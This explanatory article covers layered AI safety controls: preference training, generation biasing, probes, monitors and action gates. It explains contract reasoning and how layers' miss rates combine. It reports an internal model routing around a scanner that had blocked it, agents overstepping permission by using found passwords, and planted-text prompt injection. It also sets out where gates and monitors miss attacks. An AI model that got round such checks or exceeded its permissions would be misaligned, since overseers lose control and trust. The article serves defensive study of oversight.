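# Combining AI safety controls across training, generation and action, and when their guarantees fail to add up

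## The four kinds of control and where each one acts

Companies that build AI systems usually protect them with several safety controls at once. They train a model to prefer acceptable behaviour, adjust the text it produces, inspect its internal state and reasoning while it works, and check its actions before they take effect. Each of these controls is a *layer*, and all the layers of a deployed system, in the order they act, make up its *stack*. A stack can protect people better than any of its layers would alone, but it can also protect them less well than its designers expect, because a change to one layer can spoil conditions that another relies on.

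The idea is older than AI. Nuclear engineers call it defence in depth. They put several barriers and procedures between radioactive material and the public, so that one compensates when another fails. To protect against fire, for example, a plant's operators try to prevent it, install equipment to detect and extinguish the fires that start anyway, and make sure they can still shut the reactor down safely. Around 1990 the psychologist James Reason introduced the best-known illustration of the idea, the Swiss cheese model. Each defence is a slice of cheese whose holes keep changing in size and position, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Critics say people apply the model too widely. The sociologist Charles Perrow worried that redundancy sometimes makes a system less reliable, because extra safety devices add complexity, workers leave a check to somebody else, and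 managers run the plant faster.

Leading AI developers now describe their own work in these terms. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles, an idea it takes from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. The aim is that an incident could occur only if every defence failed. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, reports that members typically layer several measures rather than rely on any single one. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* applied defence in depth to a model's whole life, from research through internal use to public release.

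### One request to a coding assistant

Suppose a company gives its programmers an assistant that can read files, run commands on the company's machines and send email. Anthropic's Claude Code already runs commands and edits files, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have a computer and work across the apps a user connects. A programmer types, "Delete the test data we no longer need, and email the team when it is done."

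The assistant runs on a language model, a program that continues text. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. That set of probabilities is its *output distribution*. Software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model computes the probabilities through a long series of calculations, and the intermediate numbers are its *activations*. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the calculations go, and they stay fixed while the model answers requests.

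All four kinds of control apply to the programmer's request. Months earlier, *preference training* changed the model's weights so that it tends to ask before destroying anything it cannot restore. As the assistant composes its reply, *generation biasing* shifts the probabilities of the next words towards caution. There are also two *monitors*, systems that read a model's activations, reasoning or actions and flag trouble. One is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations. The other is a second model that reads the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that the assistant writes before it acts. The assistant then proposes running a command that deletes four folders and, after that, sending an email. A *gate* examines each proposal and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person.

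### What goes in, what comes out, who can change it

**Preference training** uses judgements about which responses are better to change the model's weights. Developers do this mainly through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on chosen examples, such as records of an assistant that lists the folders and asks before deleting them, until it imitates the pattern. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rates the model's own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more probable. The scores may come from people who compare responses or from another AI system that grades them against written principles. The developer controls this layer, as does anyone who holds the weights and, within limits, any customer who buys a fine-tuning service. This wider access matters because the Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful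 examples can sometimes undo the safety training. Most of the effort and expense comes before release. The drawback that remains afterwards is *false refusal*, where the model turns down a harmless request, such as an ordinary medical question.

**Generation biasing** takes in the output distribution or the activations and alters them, so that the same weights yield different text. The simplest version multiplies each token's probability by a factor and rescales the results to add up to one:

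p′(t) = w(t) p(t) / Σ w(s) p(s)

Here p(t) is the original probability of token t, w(t) is the factor for that token, and the sum runs over every possible token s. Suppose the model gives "delete" a probability of 0.6, "ask" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Factors of 0.5, 2 and 1 change these to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the assistant now asks twice as often as it deletes. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods of this kind, including SafeDecoding, which makes safe continuations more likely and harmful ones less likely, and ARGS, which uses a reward score to guide the search for a continuation.

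*Activation steering* intervenes earlier in the calculation, replacing the activations h with h + αv, where v is a fixed direction that the developer associates with some trait, such as caution, and α sets the strength. Either form of biasing needs access that customers of a closed model usually lack, so it is mainly available to the company that runs the model, or to anyone running a model whose weights are public. Xu and colleagues wanted a method for people without that access. Theirs places a written risk report before the user's request and doesn't alter the probabilities directly. Biasing adds some computation for each token, and too strong a bias can distort answers that needed no correction.

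**Probes and other monitors** take in activations, reasoning or a record of actions and produce a score or a flag. A flag only protects people if a person or another program acts on it. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold, so it needs little compute and adds hardly any delay. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a probe can detect a bad internal state even when the text looks innocent, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model, and it may generalise poorly to complicated real cases. A language model that monitors text needs more compute and can miss harm spread over many innocent-looking steps.

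Developers combine the two because they differ in price. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. *AI safety at the frontier*, a round-up of research papers from January 2026, already counted probes among the deployed safeguards of frontier models. A full system is still expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported substantial overhead when OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, along with a rule that halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Whoever runs the model controls the probes. *Rogue AI agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a business renting a closed model generally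 cannot see the activations. The business therefore has to trust the provider with that layer.

**A gate** takes in a proposed action with some of its context and returns a decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in unusual detail. A fixed list allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. The gate also allows edits inside the project folder, since programmers can review them in the project's version history. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On real traffic, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on a set of real dangerous actions, adding the second stage raised the *miss rate*, the share of harmful cases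 that a layer lets through, from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the assistant's own explanations from it so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway the decision. After a block, the assistant looks for a safer route, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over. Users can add rules and name the destinations they trust. In a badly built system, the assistant can also change the gate. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) argue that an agent can reach any control that runs inside its own process, so a gate belongs in a separate process that the agent must go through to act.

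A gate uses extra tokens, adds some delay and wrongly refuses some commands. The traditional alternative is a person who approves each command, but that person's attention runs out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their routine approval prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers guarding their own systems might do better, but the low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session.

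### Where the harm comes from

Suppose the programmer's request ends badly. The assistant may have made a mistake, such as deleting a folder that looked like test data but that another team was using. Anthropic separates such mistakes from overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but oversteps its permission, for instance by using a password it happened to find. Both count as *honest error* here, since nobody intended harm.

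The harm may instead start with a person. A *hostile user* can ask the assistant for help with an attack, or an outsider can leave *planted text* in a test file, instructing the assistant to email confidential data to a stranger. Finally, the model may have *aims of its own*. It might delete the activity logs along with the test data because a gap in the record serves an unintended objective it learned in training.

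The same gate can block the same command whether it comes from an honest mistake, an attacker or a model with aims of its own. But an attacker looks for gaps in the controls, and a model with its own aims might behave well for as long as it appears to be under test. Mistakes involve no such evasion, so a miss rate measured on them is a poor guide to the other two cases. Anthropic tuned its gate to honest mistakes, of which it had real examples, and wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

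Real incidents do not always fit these categories neatly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a way around a scanner after it blocked one of the model's steps, and stated in its reasoning that it was doing so. The model was still pursuing its assigned task, so in Anthropic's terms this was overeagerness, but it treated the control as an obstacle, much as an attacker would. OpenAI calls any behaviour out of line with people's instructions or intent misaligned, so the incident counts as misalignment under that definition even without a hidden aim.

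### What a control can guarantee

The weakest and most common guarantee is a *measured rate on a test set*, which holds for the cases in the set and others like them. In March 2026 the Claude Code gate missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In August it missed 11% of the commands in the tester experiment and 7% of a set of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to defeat it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% figure as the miss rate on real traffic. OpenAI is similarly careful with fixed tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) places them alongside monitoring and adversarial audits and sets out to explain where each falls short.

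A *statistical bound* accounts for chance in a measured rate. With 52 cases, a standard 95% interval around 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The calculation is most useful when a test finds no failures. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code through planted text, and none succeeded with the gate on. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)^720. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0042, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.42%.

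However, the attempts were not independent, because they consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would provide only 72 independent results, and the bound would rise to about 4.1%. The bound would also apply only to attacks of the kind tested, and Trajectory Labs had used attacks optimised against an older model. The zero success rate also can't be attributed to the gate alone, because on average only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a gate.

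A *rule enforced by ordinary software* can block an action whatever the model writes and whatever its reasons. Suppose the company's mail server refuses every message from the assistant to an outside address. If the code is correct and the assistant has no other way to send mail, no such message gets out. Dobrin and Chmiel used automated provers to check a rule of this type for a gate they built. The rule is that the gate *fails closed*, meaning that the action does not happen if the gate is unreachable or returns an error. One proof covers a mathematical model of the design, and the other exhaustively checks the decision function in the production code, within set limits.

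Such a proof covers only what the rule covers. This one assumes that the host machine, the network and the operator's keys are secure, and it doesn't show that the operator wrote a sensible policy. For example, a ban on outside addresses would not have protected the other team's folder. "Never" is also less certain when a classifier enforces the rule. Claude Code has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending secrets to an outside service, and Anthropic says it designed the classifier never to approve them. But the classifier has to recognise these actions first, so the promise is only as reliable as the measured rate at which it recognises them.

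## What it means for guarantees to combine

A rule on the company's mail server keeps the assistant's messages away from outsiders only if the assistant has no other way to send mail. Engineers write this kind of conditional guarantee as a *contract*, which states what a component assumes about everything around it and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. The idea goes back to proofs about computer programs in the late 1960s, and engineers now use it to design systems that mix software with machinery.

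### Contracts and how they chain

Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the standard definition. It starts from the set of all possible behaviours, where a behaviour can be a complete record of one run of the system. A contract is a pair (A, G) of subsets of that set: A contains the runs in which the assumption holds, and G the runs in which the guarantee holds. The theory treats a component M as the set of runs it allows. M meets the contract if every one of its runs that lies in A also lies in G:

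M ∩ A ⊆ G

Suppose the coding assistant works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. The sandbox's contract assumes that the operating system works correctly and guarantees that every command goes through the gate. The gate's contract assumes that every command goes through it and guarantees that no command deletes a folder outside the project without a person's approval. These contracts chain because the sandbox guarantees what the gate assumes. In any run where the operating system works, the sandbox sends every command to the gate, so the gate's assumption holds and no unapproved deletion happens. In symbols, if G₁ ⊆ A₂, the two layers together meet the contract (A₁, G₁ ∩ G₂), so anyone relying on both needs to check only A₁, that the operating system works correctly.

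A guarantee often covers only part of the next layer's assumption. The gate might also need an accurate list of the project's folders, which the sandbox doesn't supply. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a software tool that finds the unmet part and adds it to the assumptions of the whole system. The tool refuses to combine two components if each needs the other's output to satisfy its own assumption. For example, a monitor might work only while the gate protects the monitor's files, and the gate might work only while the monitor protects the gate's settings. If both fail in the same run, neither has broken its contract, because each layer's assumption was false.

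This follows from how the theory handles a false assumption. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), a state satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds there or if the assumption excludes the state, so any behaviour complies when the assumption is false. The contract then provides no guarantee, not just a weaker one. If the assistant finds a way to run commands outside the sandbox, the gate may still block most bad deletions, but nobody can infer that from the contract.

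The theory also shows when a developer can replace a layer safely. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), one contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Any component that meets the refined contract also meets the old one, so the rest of the argument still holds after the replacement. An updated language model rarely comes with an assurance that it meets the old contract. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), the classical methods don't transfer directly to AI agents, because developers specify an agent's behaviour in natural-language prompts and the agent's output varies by chance. Contracts for agents therefore often attach a probability to the guarantee.

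### What each kind of control assumes about the rest

Developers seldom write contracts for the four kinds of control, but each control depends on conditions that the rest of the stack can break.

| Control | What it might guarantee | What it assumes | A change that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | The model asks before risky deletions, at a rate measured after training | Nothing later alters how the model generates text | The developer adds activation steering after the tests |
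| Generation biasing | Text that a score rates as safe becomes more likely | The score is valid on the text the model now writes | Retraining changes the model's style, and nobody retests the score |
| Probe | It flags a bad internal state, with a measured miss rate | The activations are stable, and nobody has trained the model against the probe | An update changes the model's weights |
| Gate | Forbidden actions do not take effect | Every effect passes through the gate, and the text of the action shows the effect | A harmless-looking command starts a script that deletes files |

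Some of these conflicts arise even when the stack is working as designed. Generation biasing is meant to change what a trained model writes, so it breaks the assumption behind any rate that testers measured before they switched it on. Activation steering can also change the numbers that a probe reads. Developers can still combine these layers, but they have to measure the combined system.

The gate's assumptions have the longest history. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied programs that watch another program and stop it before it breaks a rule. The watcher must see every relevant step and be protected from tampering by the program it watches. Whoever writes the rule must also identify every way of breaking it. A ban on sending messages, for instance, has to cover both the obvious ways to send one and those buried deep in the system. Identifying every way is difficult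 with a coding assistant, because one command can start a program that does almost anything.

### Redundant and complementary layers

Layers are *redundant* if they guard against the same harm. If a monitor and a gate both check for commands that delete another team's folder, the team loses its folder only when both miss the command. The chance of this depends on how often they miss the same cases, which the next section covers. Layers are *complementary* if they guard against different harms. If one layer bans outside email to prevent leaks and another checks deletions, neither can make up for the other's failure, so one failure is enough for harm.

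Layers in a chain can look redundant when they are not. The gate's guarantee holds only if the sandbox works, so the gate can't serve as a backup for the sandbox, even though both seem to protect the folder. The argument that the folder is safe depends on both layers holding, so the arithmetic for complementary layers applies to them.

That arithmetic concerns the probability that every guarantee holds. The chain rule of probability gives it exactly:

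P(G₁ and G₂ and G₃) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ | G₁) × P(G₃ | G₁ and G₂)

Here P(G₂ | G₁) is the probability that G₂ holds in the cases where G₁ does. Such conditional probabilities are hard to measure, but a lower bound needs only each layer's own failure probability, fᵢ = 1 − P(Gᵢ). The chance that at least one layer fails cannot exceed f₁ + f₂ + f₃, because that sum counts every bad case at least once and counts a case twice or more if several layers fail in it. Therefore:

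P(G₁ and G₂ and G₃) ≥ 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

If each of three guarantees holds with probability 0.99, all of them hold with probability at least 0.97. This bound does not depend on the layers failing independently. The true figure is exactly 0.97 if no two failures coincide, about 0.9703 if they are independent, and 0.99 if they always coincide. Overlapping failures therefore hurt redundant layers but help complementary ones. Each further layer of this quality lowers the bound by another percentage point, but omitting a layer would leave the harm it guards against with no control.

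The inputs to the bound have to describe the stack in use. Suppose a gate scored 0.99 in tests where every command passed through it. If every command passes through it in only 90% of real cases, and the gate performs as well in those cases as it did in the tests, the evidence supports only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. If this is never true in real cases, the evidence supports no figure above zero.

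Harm can also occur when every layer's guarantee holds. Suppose one agent can read the payroll file but cannot send anything, and another can send email but cannot read files. Neither can leak the payroll alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden result needs several capabilities at once. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a dependency of this form, though these were ordinary task steps, not dangerous ones.

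Spera concludes that checking components one by one never gives a formal guarantee for the system, which is right if the checks ignore what the components will be connected to. But a component's contract can include assumptions about its connections. If the reading agent's contract assumes that no agent it talks to can send mail outside the company, connecting it to one that can violates the assumption, and a reviewer can see the violation. Thinking of the dangerous combination beforehand is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions among components that each work as specified. Their examples include the accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes involving the Boeing 737's MCAS software.

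### A three-layer proposal for agents

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes protecting AI agents with a chain of three contracts. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and disturb nobody during rest periods. A language model turns the instruction into a plan.

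The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, or that sends the robot into a room during rest hours or through a bathroom with its cameras on. The *operational layer* checks whether the robot is certified to operate in the building's current state. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The *functional layer* controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm as it hands over a glass. When it detects that the furniture in Room 18 has been rearranged, it reports this so that the upper layers can revise the plan. Each layer's guarantee is the assumption on which the layer below relies.

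The layers are divided by the information available at each stage. The user layer has the instruction, the policies and the caregiver's role. The operational layer adds sensor readings and an estimate of the building's state, and the functional layer adds the robot's actual movements. Suppose two runs have the same instruction and plan, but Room 15 is free in one and the procedure is under way in the other. A check based only on the plan must return the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Likewise, two runs with the same plan and building state can differ in whether the robot bumps into someone. A check at the end would have all the information, but the robot may already have done something irreversible.

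Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single layer can certify all three kinds of safety. They argue that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either leave something unchecked or rebuild the three stages inside one component. The second possibility makes their conclusion weaker than the title suggests, because one program could check the plan, then the building and then the movements. They would count that program as three layers with hidden boundaries, and they object that outsiders could not test or audit its stages separately. Their argument about timing is more persuasive, and it also applies to the coding assistant, whose plan to delete old test data can look fine until something checks who is using the folder.

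The paper illustrates the arithmetic with success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, chosen to be plausible for the three layers, which give a lower bound of 0.77. If the operational layer falls to 0.75, the bound drops to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73. Two formulas in the example that should both give the exact probability yield 0.826 and 0.857, because the illustrative inputs are inconsistent. The paper also presents another formula as a lower bound when it is an upper bound. It gives 0.830, while the exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826.

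The proposal excludes fine-tuning and other training methods because they change the model's weights, which developers often cannot access. It treats the model as a fixed black box. If the developer replaces the model, the contracts keep their structure, but every probability must be measured again. The proposal therefore covers controls around a model and leaves open how training, biasing and probes affect one another.

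Bensalem and colleagues list several problems to solve before their sketch can become a usable standard. Standard statistical bounds assume independent trials, but each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. The uncertainties in the layers' figures also accumulate when combined, and layers that share one language model may fail together. Because an assumption may be only slightly false, they would like *robust contracts*, in which a small breach of an assumption causes a proportionally small loss of the guarantee. This requires a way to measure the distance between behaviours. Engineers have one for speeds and times, but nobody has an adequate one for the meaning of a plan in words. Systems with several agents are also a problem, because the user layer checks a human's instruction but not the messages that agents send each other.

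They also respond to alternative views, arguing that having a model learn safe behaviour from end to end is useful but unlikely to replace certification, and that language models and sensors are too unpredictable for yes-or-no guarantees at the level of a whole system. They concede that three checks in a row may be too slow for fast control loops, and limit the proposal to agents that have time to plan. They also concede that a layer could be certifiably safe by blocking everything, and they offer no theory of how to balance safety against usefulness.

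### Contracts checked while an agent runs

The care-home robot is a thought experiment, but researchers have tested simpler contracts on working agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls, meaning its requests to outside software. One contract requires approval before any refund and limits a refund to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same record always gets the same verdict.

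ContrAgent distinguishes broken assumptions from broken guarantees. If a contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and the service does not, the fault lies in the agent's environment. During a run, ContrAgent intervenes once either kind of breach cannot be repaired, so the agent does not continue under a guarantee that no longer holds.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking and healthcare, using the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success here means finishing a task the rules permit, and safety means stopping one they forbid.

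| Set-up | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety under the prompted rules fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. This is consistent with the contract's checker not depending on the model. But the tasks suit the method, because their rules are explicit and mostly concern which calls the agent makes and in what order.

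A test against planted text was harder. Across recorded runs of 22 models, ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The researchers took the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, so a real deployment would have to obtain that information another way. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed what the agent wrote in its reply. These attacks break the assumption that every effect passes through the gate, because the gate has no call to check. The remaining 18% led the agent to make calls whose contents looked legitimate, which breaks the assumption that the text of an action shows its effect. ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report events faithfully. It checks a library of contracts for conflicts, but Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across several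 agents to future work.

### What a gate cannot enforce

A gate that can only watch a run and halt it cannot enforce some rules, however well it is built. Its decisions can be based only on the steps so far and the program's proposed next step, not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that such a gate can therefore enforce only *safety properties*, a technical term for rules that forbid some definite bad event. Whether a run breaks such a rule depends on that run alone. Every violation is evident after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it.

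"Ask before deleting" is a rule of this kind, but "Email the team when it is done" is not, because any unfinished run might still end with the email. The gate can stop the assistant from sending a wrong email but cannot make it send the right one, and halting the run ensures that no email is sent. ContrAgent treats such duties as pending, reminds the agent of them at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still does not comply.

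Secrecy is difficult for a different reason. Whether an email leaks the contents of a file depends on whether the email would have been different had the file been different, which a gate cannot determine from a single run. The gate can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as Schneider's example of allowing no messages after the program has read a file. But this rule causes false refusals. The assistant has to read files to find the old test data, so the rule would block its harmless email to the team.

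A monitor may be unable to enforce a deadline, even though a finite history is enough to show that the deadline was missed. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can forbid logins for three time units after a failure, because it can stop a login. But it cannot ensure that a delivery follows a request within three time units, because it cannot stop time until the delivery happens.

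Within these limits, gates combine unusually well. Halting a run early never breaks a rule about what must not happen, so several gates in a row enforce all their rules at once, provided each gate's assumptions hold. Basin and colleagues note that other researchers have modelled monitors that can also insert or suppress actions. A gate with that power could send the overdue email itself, but it would need permission to send mail, and its own mistakes could do harm.

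## How the miss rates of several layers combine

The *joint miss rate* of a stack is the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. Developers try to lower it by adding redundant layers, such as a monitor and a gate that both check deletions.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) sets out the usual argument for stacking safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. That is far better than a single technique that fails only 1% of the time. But if the ten always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and nine of them add nothing. These two results differ by a factor of a billion, so the individual miss rates are little help in estimating the stack's miss rate without knowing how the misses overlap.

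### Two layers

For two layers that judge the same input there is an exact formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use for stacks around language models:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates, and φ is the correlation between their misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The multiplication argument is the special case φ = 0. Suppose both miss rates are 10% and φ is 0.43, the median Yang (2026) measured in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* for pairs of language models judging an agent's actions. The formula gives 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%. The second layer therefore roughly halves the misses, whereas it would cut them to a tenth if the layers' misses were independent.

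A low correlation φ can be misleading when the layers differ in quality. If one layer misses 5% of cases and the other 50%, φ cannot exceed about 0.23. At that value the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection. Yang therefore reports φ alongside its largest possible value. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the formula applies to layers that receive the same input, whereas in a running stack one layer may alter the prompt before the next one receives it.

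### Some cases are harder than others

Layers can miss the same cases even when separate teams build them and share nothing. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why, for programs that separate teams write to one specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on input x. It measures how difficult x is. Two programs chosen at random fail independently on any given x, so the chance that both fail on it is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives:

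P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term comes from the multiplication argument, and the second is the variance of the difficulty. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They compare the effect to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because a tail on one coin makes the second condition more likely, and so a tail on the other.

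The effect is small with coins but can be very large with safety layers. Suppose 90% of harmful inputs are easy, and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses 82% of those. Each layer then misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10% overall. Two layers that are independent given the input jointly miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%. Ten such layers still miss about 1.4%, more than a hundred million times the rate given by multiplying their overall miss rates. Nearly all the inputs they miss are hard ones. The correlation φ between any two layers' misses is 0.64 even though the layers share no code, data or designer, so a high φ does not prove that two layers share a flaw.

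The result also depends on the mix of inputs. An attacker who could tell which inputs were hard would send only those. Each layer would then miss 82% of them, and all ten together would miss about 14%.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with rarer failures, an imaginary population of programs in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying the rates predicts that two would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. They note that nobody can normally measure θ, since this would take many independently written programs. The model explains why failures coincide, but a developer still has to measure the actual system to learn how often they do. A particular pair can also do better than average, for instance if the two programs' failures happen not to overlap.

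Eckhardt and Lee mainly studied systems that take a majority vote, where the problem can be worse. In one of their illustrations, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but under their model it takes seventeen. On inputs where more than half of all versions fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. A stack in which any single layer can block an action avoids this, because only one layer has to detect the harm.

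Building layers in different ways can reduce the overlap. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that must use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be negative. Keep the first layer from the example above, and suppose a different 10% of inputs are hard for a second layer, which misses 82% of those and 2% of everything else. Each layer still misses 10%, but together they miss only about 0.36%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, confirms that hardware can also do better than independence in theory. The gain comes from differences in which inputs are hard for each layer, and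 using a different vendor or design team does not guarantee those differences.

These differences may also shrink over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Developers who patch two safety layers against the same list of known attacks could face this trade-off, since the remaining cases would be those neither layer handles.

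### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) asked students at two universities to write twenty-seven programs from the same specification, working separately. They ran every program on a million inputs. The programs were good individually, but several of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level.

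The extra versions still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for groups of three that took a majority vote, which is about seventeen times lower. If three programs had each failed independently at the average rate, their majority vote would have failed at a rate of about 0.0000015. The real groups failed more than twenty times as often as that. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

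Supporters of the method, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, blamed the result on casual development and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson answered that six of their programs never failed in a million runs, and that the critics had not tested their own programs for independence. A later NASA experiment with twenty programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, tested for independence and also rejected it. This is good evidence that the result was not peculiar to one group of students, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

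More surprisingly, many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs. The programs still failed on the same inputs, so a reviewer who found no common mistake in the code could not have concluded that they would fail independently. Likewise, a probe and a gate may fail together even if they look nothing alike. Whether versions of a program fail independently has become topical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes, language models have made it cheap to produce many versions.

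### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang proposes a way to express overlap as a number of layers. Take the stack's joint miss rate P and the geometric mean g of its layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The number of *multiplication-equivalent layers* is:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

The effective number of layers is the number of independent layers, each missing a share g of cases, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. It is 2 for two independent layers and about 1.3 for the two 10% layers with φ = 0.43. In the example with easy and hard inputs, it is 1.2 for two layers and only 1.9 for all ten, so the ten layers together catch slightly fewer cases than two independent ones would.

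Perfect overlap gives a score of 1 only when all the layers have the same miss rate. The joint miss rate is at most the miss rate of the best layer, so the lowest possible score is ln(p_min) / ln(g), where p_min is the smallest of the miss rates. For the layers that miss 5% and 50%, this floor is about 1.6, which can look respectable for two layers even though it means that the second adds nothing. Yang reports the floor beside each score, and sometimes rescales the score so that 0 means perfect overlap and 1 means independence.

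The score measures how much the layers' misses overlap and is a poor measure of safety. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of harmful cases get a perfect score of 2, yet together they let 81% through. If no harmful case in a test gets past every layer, the test gives only a lower bound on the score, and that bound depends on the size of the test. The score also applies only to the cases tested. Yang's cases did not include an attacker who adapts to the layers, and he warns that a score near 2 offers no assurance against someone looking for cases that every layer misses.

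### When every layer fails at once

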